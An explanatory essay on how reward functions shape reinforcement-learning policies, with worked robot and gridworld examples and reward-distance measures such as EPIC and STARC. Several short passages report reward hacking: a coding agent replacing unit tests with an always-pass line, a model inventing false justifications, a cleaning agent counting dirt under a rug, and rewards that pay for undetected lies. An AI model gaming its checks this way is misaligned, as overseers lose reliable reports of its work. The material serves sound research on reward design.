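# How reward functions determine behaviour: why small changes can matter greatly, and why the reward does not show what an agent will do

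## Rewards, policies and the two claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, called the agent, takes actions and receives scores for them or their outcomes. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In the 2010s, this method produced programs that played Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. Developers now also use it to make large language models helpful and safe to talk to, and to teach them to reason through mathematics and code.

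People who build an agent this way write the rule that gives out the score, and optimisation against that rule produces the behaviour. Two claims are often made about this step. The first is that a small change to the rule can produce a large change in the behaviour, and the second is that reading the rule does not tell you what the behaviour will be. Both matter in practice because designers mostly arrive at a reward by tinkering. They watch what the trained agent does, alter the reward and train again. If the first claim is true, each small alteration risks a large change that they did not intend. If the second is true, they have to train the agent to find out what an alteration does.

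### A robot with two routes

A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome of an agent's behaviour. For example, a delivery robot that has to cross a building can follow a safe route of 10 steps, or a short route of 4 steps that ends in a fall 5% of the time. It receives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a fall, which ends the run, and −*c* for every step, where *c* is a small amount, here 0.01.

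A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. This robot has only one real choice, at the start, so its policy is how it picks a route. It might always take the safe route, always take the short one, or toss a coin to decide.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects over a run. On the short route the return depends on luck. Nineteen times in 20 it is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and once in 20 it is −1 − 0.04 = −1.04. We compare policies by their average return, called the expected return.

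| Route | Steps | Expected reward at the end | Step costs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Short | 4 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return under a given reward function. Here the optimal policy is to always take the safe route, which has an expected return of 0.90. The coin-tossing robot averages 0.88. If the step cost were high enough, the short route would be optimal instead. A problem like this one always has an optimal policy, but it may have more than one. A tie occurs when two actions or policies share the same highest value.

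Nothing in the example loses value by arriving late. In many problems it does, partly because an agent that runs forever could otherwise pile up an infinite total. The standard device is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, so the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps. If the robot discounted at 0.9, the +1 at the end of the safe route would shrink to about 0.39, and the expected returns would be 0.32 for the safe route and 0.62 for the short one. The best behaviour would then switch from the safe route to the short one, even though the reward function would be the same. From here on, the robot uses γ = 1 again.

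The last definition is the one that does most of the work in the mathematics. An action value is the expected return from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. At the start the robot's two action values are 0.90 and 0.86, and the difference between the best and the next best, 0.04, is the action gap. One can compute action values backwards from the end. The last step of the short route is worth 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, the step before it 0.88, and so on back to 0.86. In general,

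value of an action = immediate reward + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next situation).

An optimal policy takes, in every situation, an action with the highest value.

### What the designers wanted and what training delivers

The specified reward is the reward function used in training. The intended objective is what the designers wanted, whether or not anyone could write it down. The robot's specified reward is +1 for a delivery and −1 for a fall. Suppose the designers would give up fifty deliveries to avoid one fall, because a fall wrecks the machine. Then −1 is far too small a penalty, but at *c* = 0.01 nobody would notice, because the optimal policy takes the safe route anyway. A reward can be far from the intended objective and still produce the intended behaviour in the situations anyone has looked at.

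Agents often score well on the specified reward without achieving the intended objective, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* describes a well-known early case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The specified reward was the game's score, while the intended objective was to finish the race, and the agent found a way to get a high score that its designers did not want.

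There is a second gap between the optimal policy and the trained agent. By "trained agent" I mean the policy that training actually produces.

The robot can learn about falls only by falling. If it tries the short route ten times, there is a 60% chance that it never falls, in which case the short route will have averaged 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the safe route. A robot that fixes its policy at that point will prefer the wrong route, even though nothing is wrong with the reward function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the general point in a comment on his essay *Reward Function Design* (2025). He says that given infinite time in a finite and fully explored environment, most algorithms do produce an agent that maximises the reward, but that outside those conditions "all bets are off".

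People discussing reward functions tend to confuse three things: the best possible behaviour under a reward, the behaviour that training produces, and the harm that follows when either differs from what the designers wanted. A reward-to-behaviour map takes a reward function to the policy it yields. There are two such maps, one leading to the optimal policy and the other to the trained agent's policy. Most theorems are about the optimal policy, while most experiments and all incidents involve trained agents.

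### How language models get their rewards

The same vocabulary fits a language model, though less obviously. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical study of the map from rewards to optimal policies, describes the situation as the text so far and an action as the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The next situation is the old text with the new token added. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. The reward is a number given to the finished response, and developers have two main ways of getting it.

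In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give any response to a prompt a single score, with preferred responses scoring higher. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the standard method, which fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. That penalty is a form of regularisation, an added term that keeps a policy random to some degree or close to a starting policy. The specified reward in RLHF is therefore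 a large neural network fitted to noisy human judgements, and nobody can read it the way they can read "+1 for reaching the goal".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the reward as 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a suite of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and compare its output with the expected result. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, also allows for graded scores. Training samples responses, checks them and makes the successful ones more likely. The objective is still to maximise expected reward, as in RLHF, and only the source of the reward differs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a check is less noisy than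 human opinion, but successes may be rare, and even a sound check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Two programs that pass every test earn the same reward, even if one is much harder to read or maintain.

Automatic checks do not necessarily close the gap between specified reward and intended objective. *Soft-SVeRL* calls rewards from such checks reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy". That seems right when the check compares a final answer with a stored one that the model cannot alter. It fails in a case that *Reward Function Design* cites, where a coding agent can get a high score by replacing the unit tests with a line that always reports success. Even a check that the model cannot alter may leave relevant behaviour unmeasured. Xu points out that a model rewarded only for correct final answers may reach them by a shortcut and then make up a plausible but false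 justification without losing any reward.

### Sensitivity and opacity

The sensitivity claim is that *some pairs of reward functions are close together but yield policies that are far apart.* This claim is weak, since one such pair would make it true. A stronger version, and the one that would worry a designer, is that the rewards people actually train on tend to be near such a pair. Both versions need a measure of distance between rewards and another between policies.

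The opacity claim is that *a reader cannot tell from the reward function alone which policy it yields.* Whether this holds depends on what else the reader knows. The robot's reward function contains the numbers +1, −1 and 0.01, but not the lengths of the routes or the 5% chance of a fall, which are facts about the building. A reader with only the reward function therefore cannot say which way the robot will go, but one who also has the floor plan can work it out with a minute of arithmetic. The stronger version of the claim is that even a reader who knows the environment and the training method has no practical way to find the behaviour except to run the optimisation and look at the result.

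A reader can also misunderstand the reward itself. Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". These are the same reward function, because a lie can be penalised only if something detects it, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. Someone who relies on the designer's label for the rule will expect honesty, but the rule rewards undetected lies as much as honesty.

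Neither sensitivity nor opacity implies the other, though people often assert them together. Imagine a machine with a thousand settings and a printed table of what it does at each. At setting 417 it circles to the left, at 418 it stands still, and at 419 it climbs the stairs. The machine is extremely sensitive, because neighbouring settings have nothing in common, but anyone with the table can read off its behaviour. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent on a line receives a reward of *c* times its position *x*. The agent should go right if *c* is positive and left if it is negative. The best policy changes abruptly at *c* = 0 and small changes in *c* make no difference elsewhere, so it is easy to predict for every value of *c*.

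Byrnes illustrates how sensitive behaviour is to the reward with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs are swapped, training will produce an expert at losing. He describes this as a "tiny code change" with wildly different results. The change to the code is tiny, but the reward for every win and every loss moves from one end of its range to the other. The result is also entirely predictable, so the example is not evidence that behaviour is hard to predict from a reward.

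The opposite combination is a map that is opaque without being sensitive. A slight change to the reward only ever shifts the policy slightly, but working out any single policy takes years of computation. Entropy regularisation can produce something close to this. It adds a bonus for randomness to the return, so that the best policy spreads its choices instead of committing to one action. Xu proves that this makes the map from reward to policy smooth, at some loss of optimality. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the robot's best policy takes the safe route about 60% of the time, and raising the step cost from 0.010 to 0.011 lowers that to about 58%. This is easy to calculate for two routes. The map is still smooth for a language model, but nobody can do the calculation, because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row.

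The claims do affect each other in one practical way. A designer who has watched one trained agent knows something about the agents that similar rewards would produce, even without being able to compute them, if the map from rewards to policies is smooth in that region. Where the map jumps, a small edit to the reward may make that experience useless, leaving the designer with only the reward function to go on.

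## What counts as a small change to a reward, and a large change in behaviour

Programmers tend to judge the size of an edit by how much code they changed. By that measure, small changes to a reward can obviously cause large changes in behaviour, as the example of AlphaZero's swapped signs shows. Other measures make this claim trivial in a different way, and a few make it worth arguing about.

### An inverted reward at OpenAI

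OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which the reward was upside down. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. They fitted the reward model to human labellers' picks of the best of four continuations. The paper behind the post, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gives the full reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

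R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the model it started from. The last term is the penalty for drifting. A response loses reward if the new model makes it much likelier than the old one did, and β sets the price.

While tidying up the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards the lowest scores while still keeping it close to natural language, as if the objective were −r − β log(π/ρ). The instructions told labellers to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and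 noticed only once training had finished.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a popular retelling by Writer, attributes this to a typo in a single minus sign. OpenAI does not say how many characters changed. We would learn little from the number anyway, because an engineer can rewrite a whole reward program without changing any reward it gives. With a reward model, there may be no line of code to edit. The engineer changes the labels or the instructions, and finds out after retraining how the scores changed. The length of an edit matters mainly because short coding mistakes are easy to miss.

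### Comparing the numbers

A better approach is to compare the rewards themselves. The simplest measure is the largest difference at any step, which mathematicians call the sup norm:

‖R − R′‖∞ = the maximum of |R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′)|,

where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. Raising the delivery robot's step cost from 0.010 to 0.011 is an edit of size 0.001. Swapping its +1 for a delivery with its −1 for a fall is an edit of size 2.

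Nobody can check every possible input to a neural reward model, so in practice people average over a data set instead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write this average difference as

D(R, R′) = ( average of |R − R′|^p )^(1/p).

With p = 1 it is the plain average, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square, which gives large differences more weight. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's output. Reversing the sign of these scores changes them by 2 in root mean square, twice their standard deviation. So the GPT-2 bug was numerically a very large change to the reward, however few characters of code it took.

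The average difference between two rewards depends on the data used to measure it. Suppose a designer changes the robot's reward for a fall from −1 to +1, and compares the old and new rewards on a thousand runs along the safe route. The robot never falls on the safe route, so the average difference is exactly 0. But under the new reward the short route is worth 0.96 and the safe route 0.90, so the best policy changes from taking the safe route to taking the short one.

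*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out a worse problem with raw numerical distance. If we multiply any non-constant reward function by a small enough number, the result is as close as we like to its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders. Dividing all the robot's rewards by 1,000 leaves the safe route best. Flipping the signs then changes no reward by more than 0.002, but makes the short route best. So if "small" means small in raw numbers, the sensitivity claim is true for practically any reward, for a reason that has nothing to do with the task. The measure also fails in the other direction, since R and 1,000 × R are far apart but rank all policies identically.

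### Changes that leave the best policy alone

A useful distance has to disregard the differences that do not matter, so we need to know which those are.

Doubling every reward doubles every expected return. The robot's routes become worth 1.80 and 1.72, and the safe one is still best. The same goes for any positive factor. It stops being true when training includes a regularisation term that does not double as well. With the drift penalty, Ziegler and colleagues give the best policy as

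π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

so doubling r has the same effect as halving β. With the entropy bonus from the earlier example, at a weight of 0.1, doubling the robot's rewards raises its use of the safe route from about 60% to about 69%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a general result of this kind for two standard models of noisily optimal behaviour, neither of which is indifferent to scale.

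Adding a constant *b* to the reward at every step does not change how policies rank if every run lasts the same number of steps, because every policy gains the same amount. The same is true in a task that never ends, where every policy gains *b*/(1 − γ). However, the robot's routes have different lengths. Subtracting 0.01 from every step lowers the safe route's return from 0.90 to 0.80 and the short route's from 0.86 to 0.82, so the short route becomes the better one. Adding enough to make the reward at every step positive would favour long routes instead, and a robot with no limit on its steps would never arrive.

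A language model usually gets one score per response, so adding a constant does no harm if every response receives it. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. If they had subtracted 3 from the reward model's scores but not from that −1, the average continuation would have scored −3, and the model would have done better by leaving the full stop out.

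The least obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a goal may wander for a long time without learning anything, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and add

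F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Their theorem is that the optimal policies remain exactly the same, whatever the rules of the environment. They also proved a converse. As Gleave and colleagues state it, for any addition that is not of this form there is some reward and some environment in which none of the old optimal policies is still optimal.

The proof that shaping is harmless takes a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added rewards, with discounting, come to

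[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each bracket adds a term that the next one takes away: +γΦ(s₁) and then −γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) and then −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only the two ends of the sum survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the term with γ^T goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

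Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potentials in physics. A hiker's net gain in height depends only on where the walk begins and ends. Similarly, with γ = 1, the shaping rewards around a loop sum to zero, so an agent cannot accumulate them by going in circles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not have this form.

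The theorem doesn't limit the size of the potential Φ, so a designer can change every reward by thousands without changing the best policy. In tasks that end, though, the potential should have the same value at every possible ending, normally 0. If the robot's potential were 0 at the goal but 1 at the bottom of a fall, the short route would gain 0.05 on average, giving it 0.91 compared with 0.90 for the safe route.

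The theorem also implies that shaping preserves a bad optimum. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent to clean a five-by-five grid, with a potential that rose as the agent got nearer to the next patch of dirt or the bin. The specified reward counted dirt under a rug as clean. Shaping was meant to help the agent find this reward and could not change what it counted. The trained agent covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin.

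Shaping that is harmless to the optimal policy can still affect the trained agent. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different guesses about its action values. A poor potential is like poor first guesses, and according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024) it can slow learning and waste exploration.

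### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that disregards shaping, scale and constants. It has two steps. The first replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. In words, it subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and takes off an overall constant. To see why this removes shaping, suppose a designer raises the potential of s by 5. Every reward for leaving s falls by 5, but so does the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The same happens at s′.

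The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of sample steps and sets the distance to √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on scale, so R and 1,000 × R are at distance 0. A reward and its negative are at distance 1, the maximum. Multiplying both by a tiny ε does not bring them closer, so it no longer makes the sensitivity claim trivial.

EPIC does not use the rules of the environment, which has advantages and drawbacks. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a small grid, one of which puts a cliff beside the direct path. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff reward is to keep well away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which indicates a difference that would not affect the optimal policy if the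 agent never slipped.

However, EPIC ignores constant shifts in reward, which is right for the endless tasks its designers assumed. For the delivery robot, it would give step penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 a distance of 0 if the sample contained only steps taken during runs, even though the best route differs. EPIC would detect the difference only if the sample also included time after a run ends, when both rewards are zero.

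EPIC distances also depend on the data used to compute them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact computation needs every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments, so users normally work from samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than at the goal. On data from random movement, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from preferences was 0.069 away. But agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, and agents trained on the learned reward averaged −5.6, almost as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. When the data mixed random and expert movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

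STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that do use the rules of the environment, and so can disregard one more kind of difference. The end of the robot's short route pays +1 or −1, which averages 0.90. A flat 0.90 there, fall or no fall, would give the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues remove such differences together with shaping. They pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and write V(s) for its expected return from s. They then replace each reward by the average, over everything that might happen next, of

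R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

Averaging over what happens next removes the difference between a reward of +1 or −1 that averages 0.90 and a reward of 0.90 every time. The V terms remove shaping, because adding a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s). Skalse and Abate then divide each adjusted reward function by its overall size, which removes differences in scale, and measure the distance between the results. They halve that distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

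The robot's short route becomes better than the safe one at a step cost of about 0.0167. If we treat each route as a single choice, with its expected return as the reward, the STARC distance between two step costs depends only on which route is better under each. The distance is therefore 0 between step costs of 0.010 and 0.016, and 1 between 0.016 and 0.017. An edit that switches the route is the largest possible edit by this measure, so the sensitivity claim is false for this robot.

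However, this depends on the robot having only two options. If it can also stay in its dock for a return of 0, either route is far better than staying under both step costs. The distance between the rewards with step costs of 0.016 and 0.017 then drops to about 0.003, but the best route still changes. So the sensitivity claim can be true even when the distance is designed to count only differences that matter, and in this example it does not depend on the choice of units.

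STARC does better than EPIC in tests by Skalse and colleagues. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. Estimating the distance in larger environments is harder. In a simulation of a robot arm, they estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself as 0.90, when the true distance is 0, and the distance between the reward and its negative as 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but were too inaccurate to show that a particular edit was safe.

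### Actions, places and results

The most literal way to measure a change in behaviour is to count the situations in which two policies choose different actions or, for policies with some randomness, to compare the probabilities they give each action. Ziegler and colleagues tracked the average of log(π/ρ) over the trained model's responses, known as the KL divergence, and held it at 10 for the happy continuations, which were each 24 tokens long. A typical token was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, but these small changes compounded, making a typical whole continuation about 22,000 times as likely.

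Another way to measure a change in behaviour is to compare where the agent goes. Researchers count how often a policy passes through each situation, giving later visits less weight, and call these counts the occupancy measure. A robot that always takes the safe route and one that always takes the short route differ in a single decision, but they share no corridors after the first junction. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

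Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. An agent might change nearly everything it does by switching to a different route that is just as good. Designers care about the return under the intended objective. When the robot's step cost goes from 0.016 to 0.017 and the robot switches to the short route, it loses only 0.004 of return under the old reward. But to its designers, one fall cancels out the value of fifty deliveries, so the value of a trip, leaving out step costs, drops from 1 to 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55. A small STARC distance between the old reward and the new one limits how much return the agent can lose under the old reward, but not how much it can lose under the intended objective, which may be far from both rewards.

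The table sorts the cases by the largest change to any one reward, where small means 0.01 or less and large means 1 or more. Doubling the rewards and shaping them show that a large change can leave behaviour the same. Flipping a sign belongs at the bottom right, however short the edit, because it greatly changes both the reward and the behaviour. The claim that behaviour is sensitive to the reward is about the top right, where a small change to the reward causes a large change in behaviour.

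| | Small effect: the same policy stays best | Large effect: a different policy becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Raising the robot's step cost from 0.010 to 0.011 | Raising the robot's step cost from 0.016 to 0.017; subtracting 0.01 from every step when the routes differ in length |
| Large edit | Doubling every reward; adding 1 to every step when all runs have the same length; adding a large potential-based shaping reward | Reversing the sign of every reward; subtracting 1 from every step when the routes differ in length |

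## Why the best behaviour can switch abruptly

In the delivery robot example, changing only the penalty for each step can switch the best route. If the penalty is *c*, the safe route has an expected return of 1 − 10*c* and the short route has 0.90 − 4*c*. These are equal when 6*c* = 0.10, so the switching point is 1/60, or about 0.0167, as given earlier.

| Step cost | Safe route | Short route | Best return | Falls under the best policy |
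|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.900 | none |
| 0.016 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.840 | none |
| 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 5% of trips |
| 0.020 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 5% of trips |

The best policy stays the same from 0.010 to 0.016, but at 0.017 the fall rate jumps from 0 to 5%. The best return drops only from 0.840 to 0.832, so someone monitoring the robot's average return would have no reason to suspect a change of route, however bad the falls are under the intended objective.

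On a graph of return against step penalty, each route is a straight line whose steepness is the route's number of steps. The best return at any penalty is given by the higher line. The lines cross at a penalty of 1/60, where the best choice switches from the longer route to the shorter one. The best return changes slope there but stays continuous, while the agent's fall rate jumps.

Suppose the robot can also jump into the pit at once. That takes one step and returns −1 − *c*, which beats the short route when 3*c* is more than 1.90, or *c* is above about 0.633. Each step then loses so many points that the robot does better by jumping than by walking to the goal. If the robot instead earns points for every step and can walk for as long as it likes, then without discounting even a millionth of a point per step is enough to keep it from ever finishing. With γ = 0.99, walking forever is worth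 only 100 times the reward per step, so a robot standing next to the goal will still deliver unless each step earns more than about 0.01.

### A textbook grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010), has a larger example of the same kind. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, starting at the bottom left. The top right square ends the run with +1, and the square below it ends the run with −1. The second square of the middle row is a wall. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward, and the best policy depends on its value.

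| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | From almost every square, head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of the −1, even if that means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |

Six other policies are optimal in the ranges the table leaves out. One of them is best at a reward of −0.04, the value used in most of the chapter's calculations. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws this policy square by square and describes it as conservative, though not as conservative as possible. From the third square of the bottom row, the agent turns back and takes the long way round, although the direct way up, past the −1 exit, is much shorter.

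At that square, turning back is only slightly better than going up. Hahsler, in *MDP*, computes their action values as 0.6514 and 0.6325, an action gap of about 0.019. Solving the same equations with a variable step cost *c* gives values of about 0.948 − 7.42*c* for turning back and 0.773 − 3.52*c* for going up, for costs near 0.04. The two values are equal at a cost of about 0.045, so raising the cost from 0.04 to 0.05 would send the agent up past the exit.

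The threshold at −0.0221 comes from the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit. If the agent tries to move left, it leaves the corner after 1.1 attempts on average, but one time in nine it slips up into the −1 exit. If it pushes down against the wall instead, it can't slip up, but it has to wait for a sideways slip, which takes 10 attempts on average. Pushing down therefore takes 8.9 more steps on average, but it avoids a one in nine chance of losing about 1.77, the difference between the next square's value (about 0.77) and −1. That risk is an average loss of 0.197, which equals the loss from 8.9 extra steps when each step loses 0.0221.

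### Why values are stable and choices are not

Both examples have a stable part and an unstable part, and this is true of reward functions in general. Suppose a designer changes every reward by at most ε, and let *D* be the largest change that this causes in any action value. In the formula for action values, the immediate reward changes by at most ε. The discounted value of the next situation changes by at most γ*D*, since changing every number in a list by at most *D* cannot change the largest one by more than *D*. Therefore

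*D* ≤ ε + γ*D*, which gives *D* ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Xu starts from this standard result to develop a theory of how optimal policies depend on rewards. At γ = 0.99, changing every reward by 0.001 changes each action value by at most 0.1.

The instability comes from picking the action with the highest value. Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if every situation has a single best action under the given reward function and all those near it. Xu also proves that when a finite number of actions, two or more, tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change to that reward function can switch the optimal policy abruptly.

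The second proof works backwards. Take two tied actions, and suppose the agent picks the first. Raise the action value of the second by ε and leave the first alone. The formula for action values can be rearranged to find a reward function that produces any given set of them:

reward for an action = value of that action − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next situation).

So some reward function gives exactly the altered values. Xu shows that it differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε. Under this new reward function, only the second action is best. However small we make ε, the agent will still switch completely from one action to the other.

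An agent that splits its choices evenly between tied actions can still switch abruptly. If *m* actions tie and a small change in reward makes one of them best, that action's probability rises from 1/*m* to 1. The increase is (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is half for two tied actions and 99% for a hundred.

When two actions are exactly tied for optimal, the slightest change to the reward can make one of them no longer optimal. But a small change cannot make a clearly worse action optimal. At *c* = 1/60, both of the robot's routes are optimal. Only the safe route is optimal just below that cost, and only the short route is optimal just above it. Jumping into the pit is far from optimal at all of these costs.

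Xu writes that when the best action is unique, small adjustments to a reward model lead only to minor, predictable changes in the text. If an optimal policy chooses from a finite list of tokens and one token is uniquely best, a small enough adjustment causes no change at all, because there is nothing between one token and the next. Actions on a continuous scale can change gradually. For example, a car's best speed can rise smoothly as the reward for arriving early increases. But its best steering angle round an obstacle in the middle of the road can still jump from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right, because driving straight ahead would hit the obstacle.

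These theorems concern optimal policies, whereas the experiments in which Xu altered the rewards of language models concern trained agents.

### The borders between policies

The lines in the robot example are straight because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is how often the policy collects that reward, with later occasions discounted. Changing the reward function changes the rewards in the sum but not the weights, so the return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7*, a textbook exercise, asks students to find every threshold in the grid and suggests proving this linearity first.

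For the robot, let *g* be the reward for a delivery and *f* the reward for a fall. The safe route then returns *g* − 10*c* and the short route 0.95*g* + 0.05*f* − 4*c*. The safe route is better when

*g* − *f* > 120*c*.

Each possible reward function is a point in a space with coordinates *g*, *f* and *c*, and the border between the two routes is a plane through the origin. Jumping into the pit returns *f* − *c*, so the short route is better than jumping when *g* − *f* is more than about 3.16*c*. When the step cost is positive, the best behaviour therefore depends only on the ratio of *g* − *f* to *c*. The robot should take the safe route if this ratio is above 120, take the short route if it is between 3.16 and 120, and jump if it is below 3.16.

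The picture is the same with more rewards and more policies, except that the space has more dimensions. For each deterministic policy (one that always makes the same choice in the same situation), the reward functions under which it is optimal form a region with flat sides that all pass through the origin. This region is called a cone, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number moves it along a line from the origin without leaving the region. The best policy stays the same as long as the reward function stays inside one cone, and switches when the reward function crosses into another.

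This picture shows why the changes in the previous section are harmless. Doubling every reward moves the point directly away from the origin, so it stays in the same cone. Potential-based shaping moves the point parallel to all the borders, so even a very large shaping reward never takes it across one. Distance is misleading near the origin, where all the cones meet and a tiny step can reach any of them.

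The cones are convex, which means that a policy that is optimal under two reward functions is also optimal under every weighted average of them. Another policy could do better on the average only by doing better on at least one of the two. A designer who knows that the safe route is best at *c* = 0.001 and at *c* = 0.016 therefore does not need to check the costs in between. In the grid, a policy that stops being optimal as the step cost rises never becomes optimal again.

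Any one line also crosses fewer borders than the number of policies might suggest. The agent must choose among four actions in each of nine squares, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. Varying the reward per step gives only the ten ranges that Russell and Norvig mention. But a designer who changes several rewards at once can move in many other directions, and may cross borders that this line does not.

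### How large a change is safe

The bound on action values also gives a safe margin. If the rewards change by at most ε, the value of the best action falls by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the value of the next best rises by at most the same amount. The choice cannot change if the action gap is more than

2ε/(1 − γ).

If this holds in every situation, the whole policy stays the same. The gap has to exceed 20ε when γ = 0.9, 200ε when γ = 0.99, and 2,000ε when γ = 0.999. In a problem with γ = 0.99, an action gap of 0.019, like the one in the grid, would guarantee the same choice only if no reward changed by more than about 0.0001.

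Some problems are this sensitive. Suppose an agent chooses once between two machines and must then run the chosen one forever. The first machine gives a reward of 0.500 per step and the second gives 0.502. With γ = 0.99, the action gap is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. Adding just over 0.001 to every reward from the first machine and subtracting the same amount from every reward from the second reverses the choice. The action gap was 200 times 0.001, so the margin is exactly right in this case.

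The margin is too cautious when the two actions lead to similar futures. If an agent in a corridor takes one step the wrong way, it can turn round and then pass through the same squares it would have visited anyway. Most of the effect of any change to the reward is then the same for both action values and cancels out. The action gap is small, but an edit to the reward can change it only slightly.

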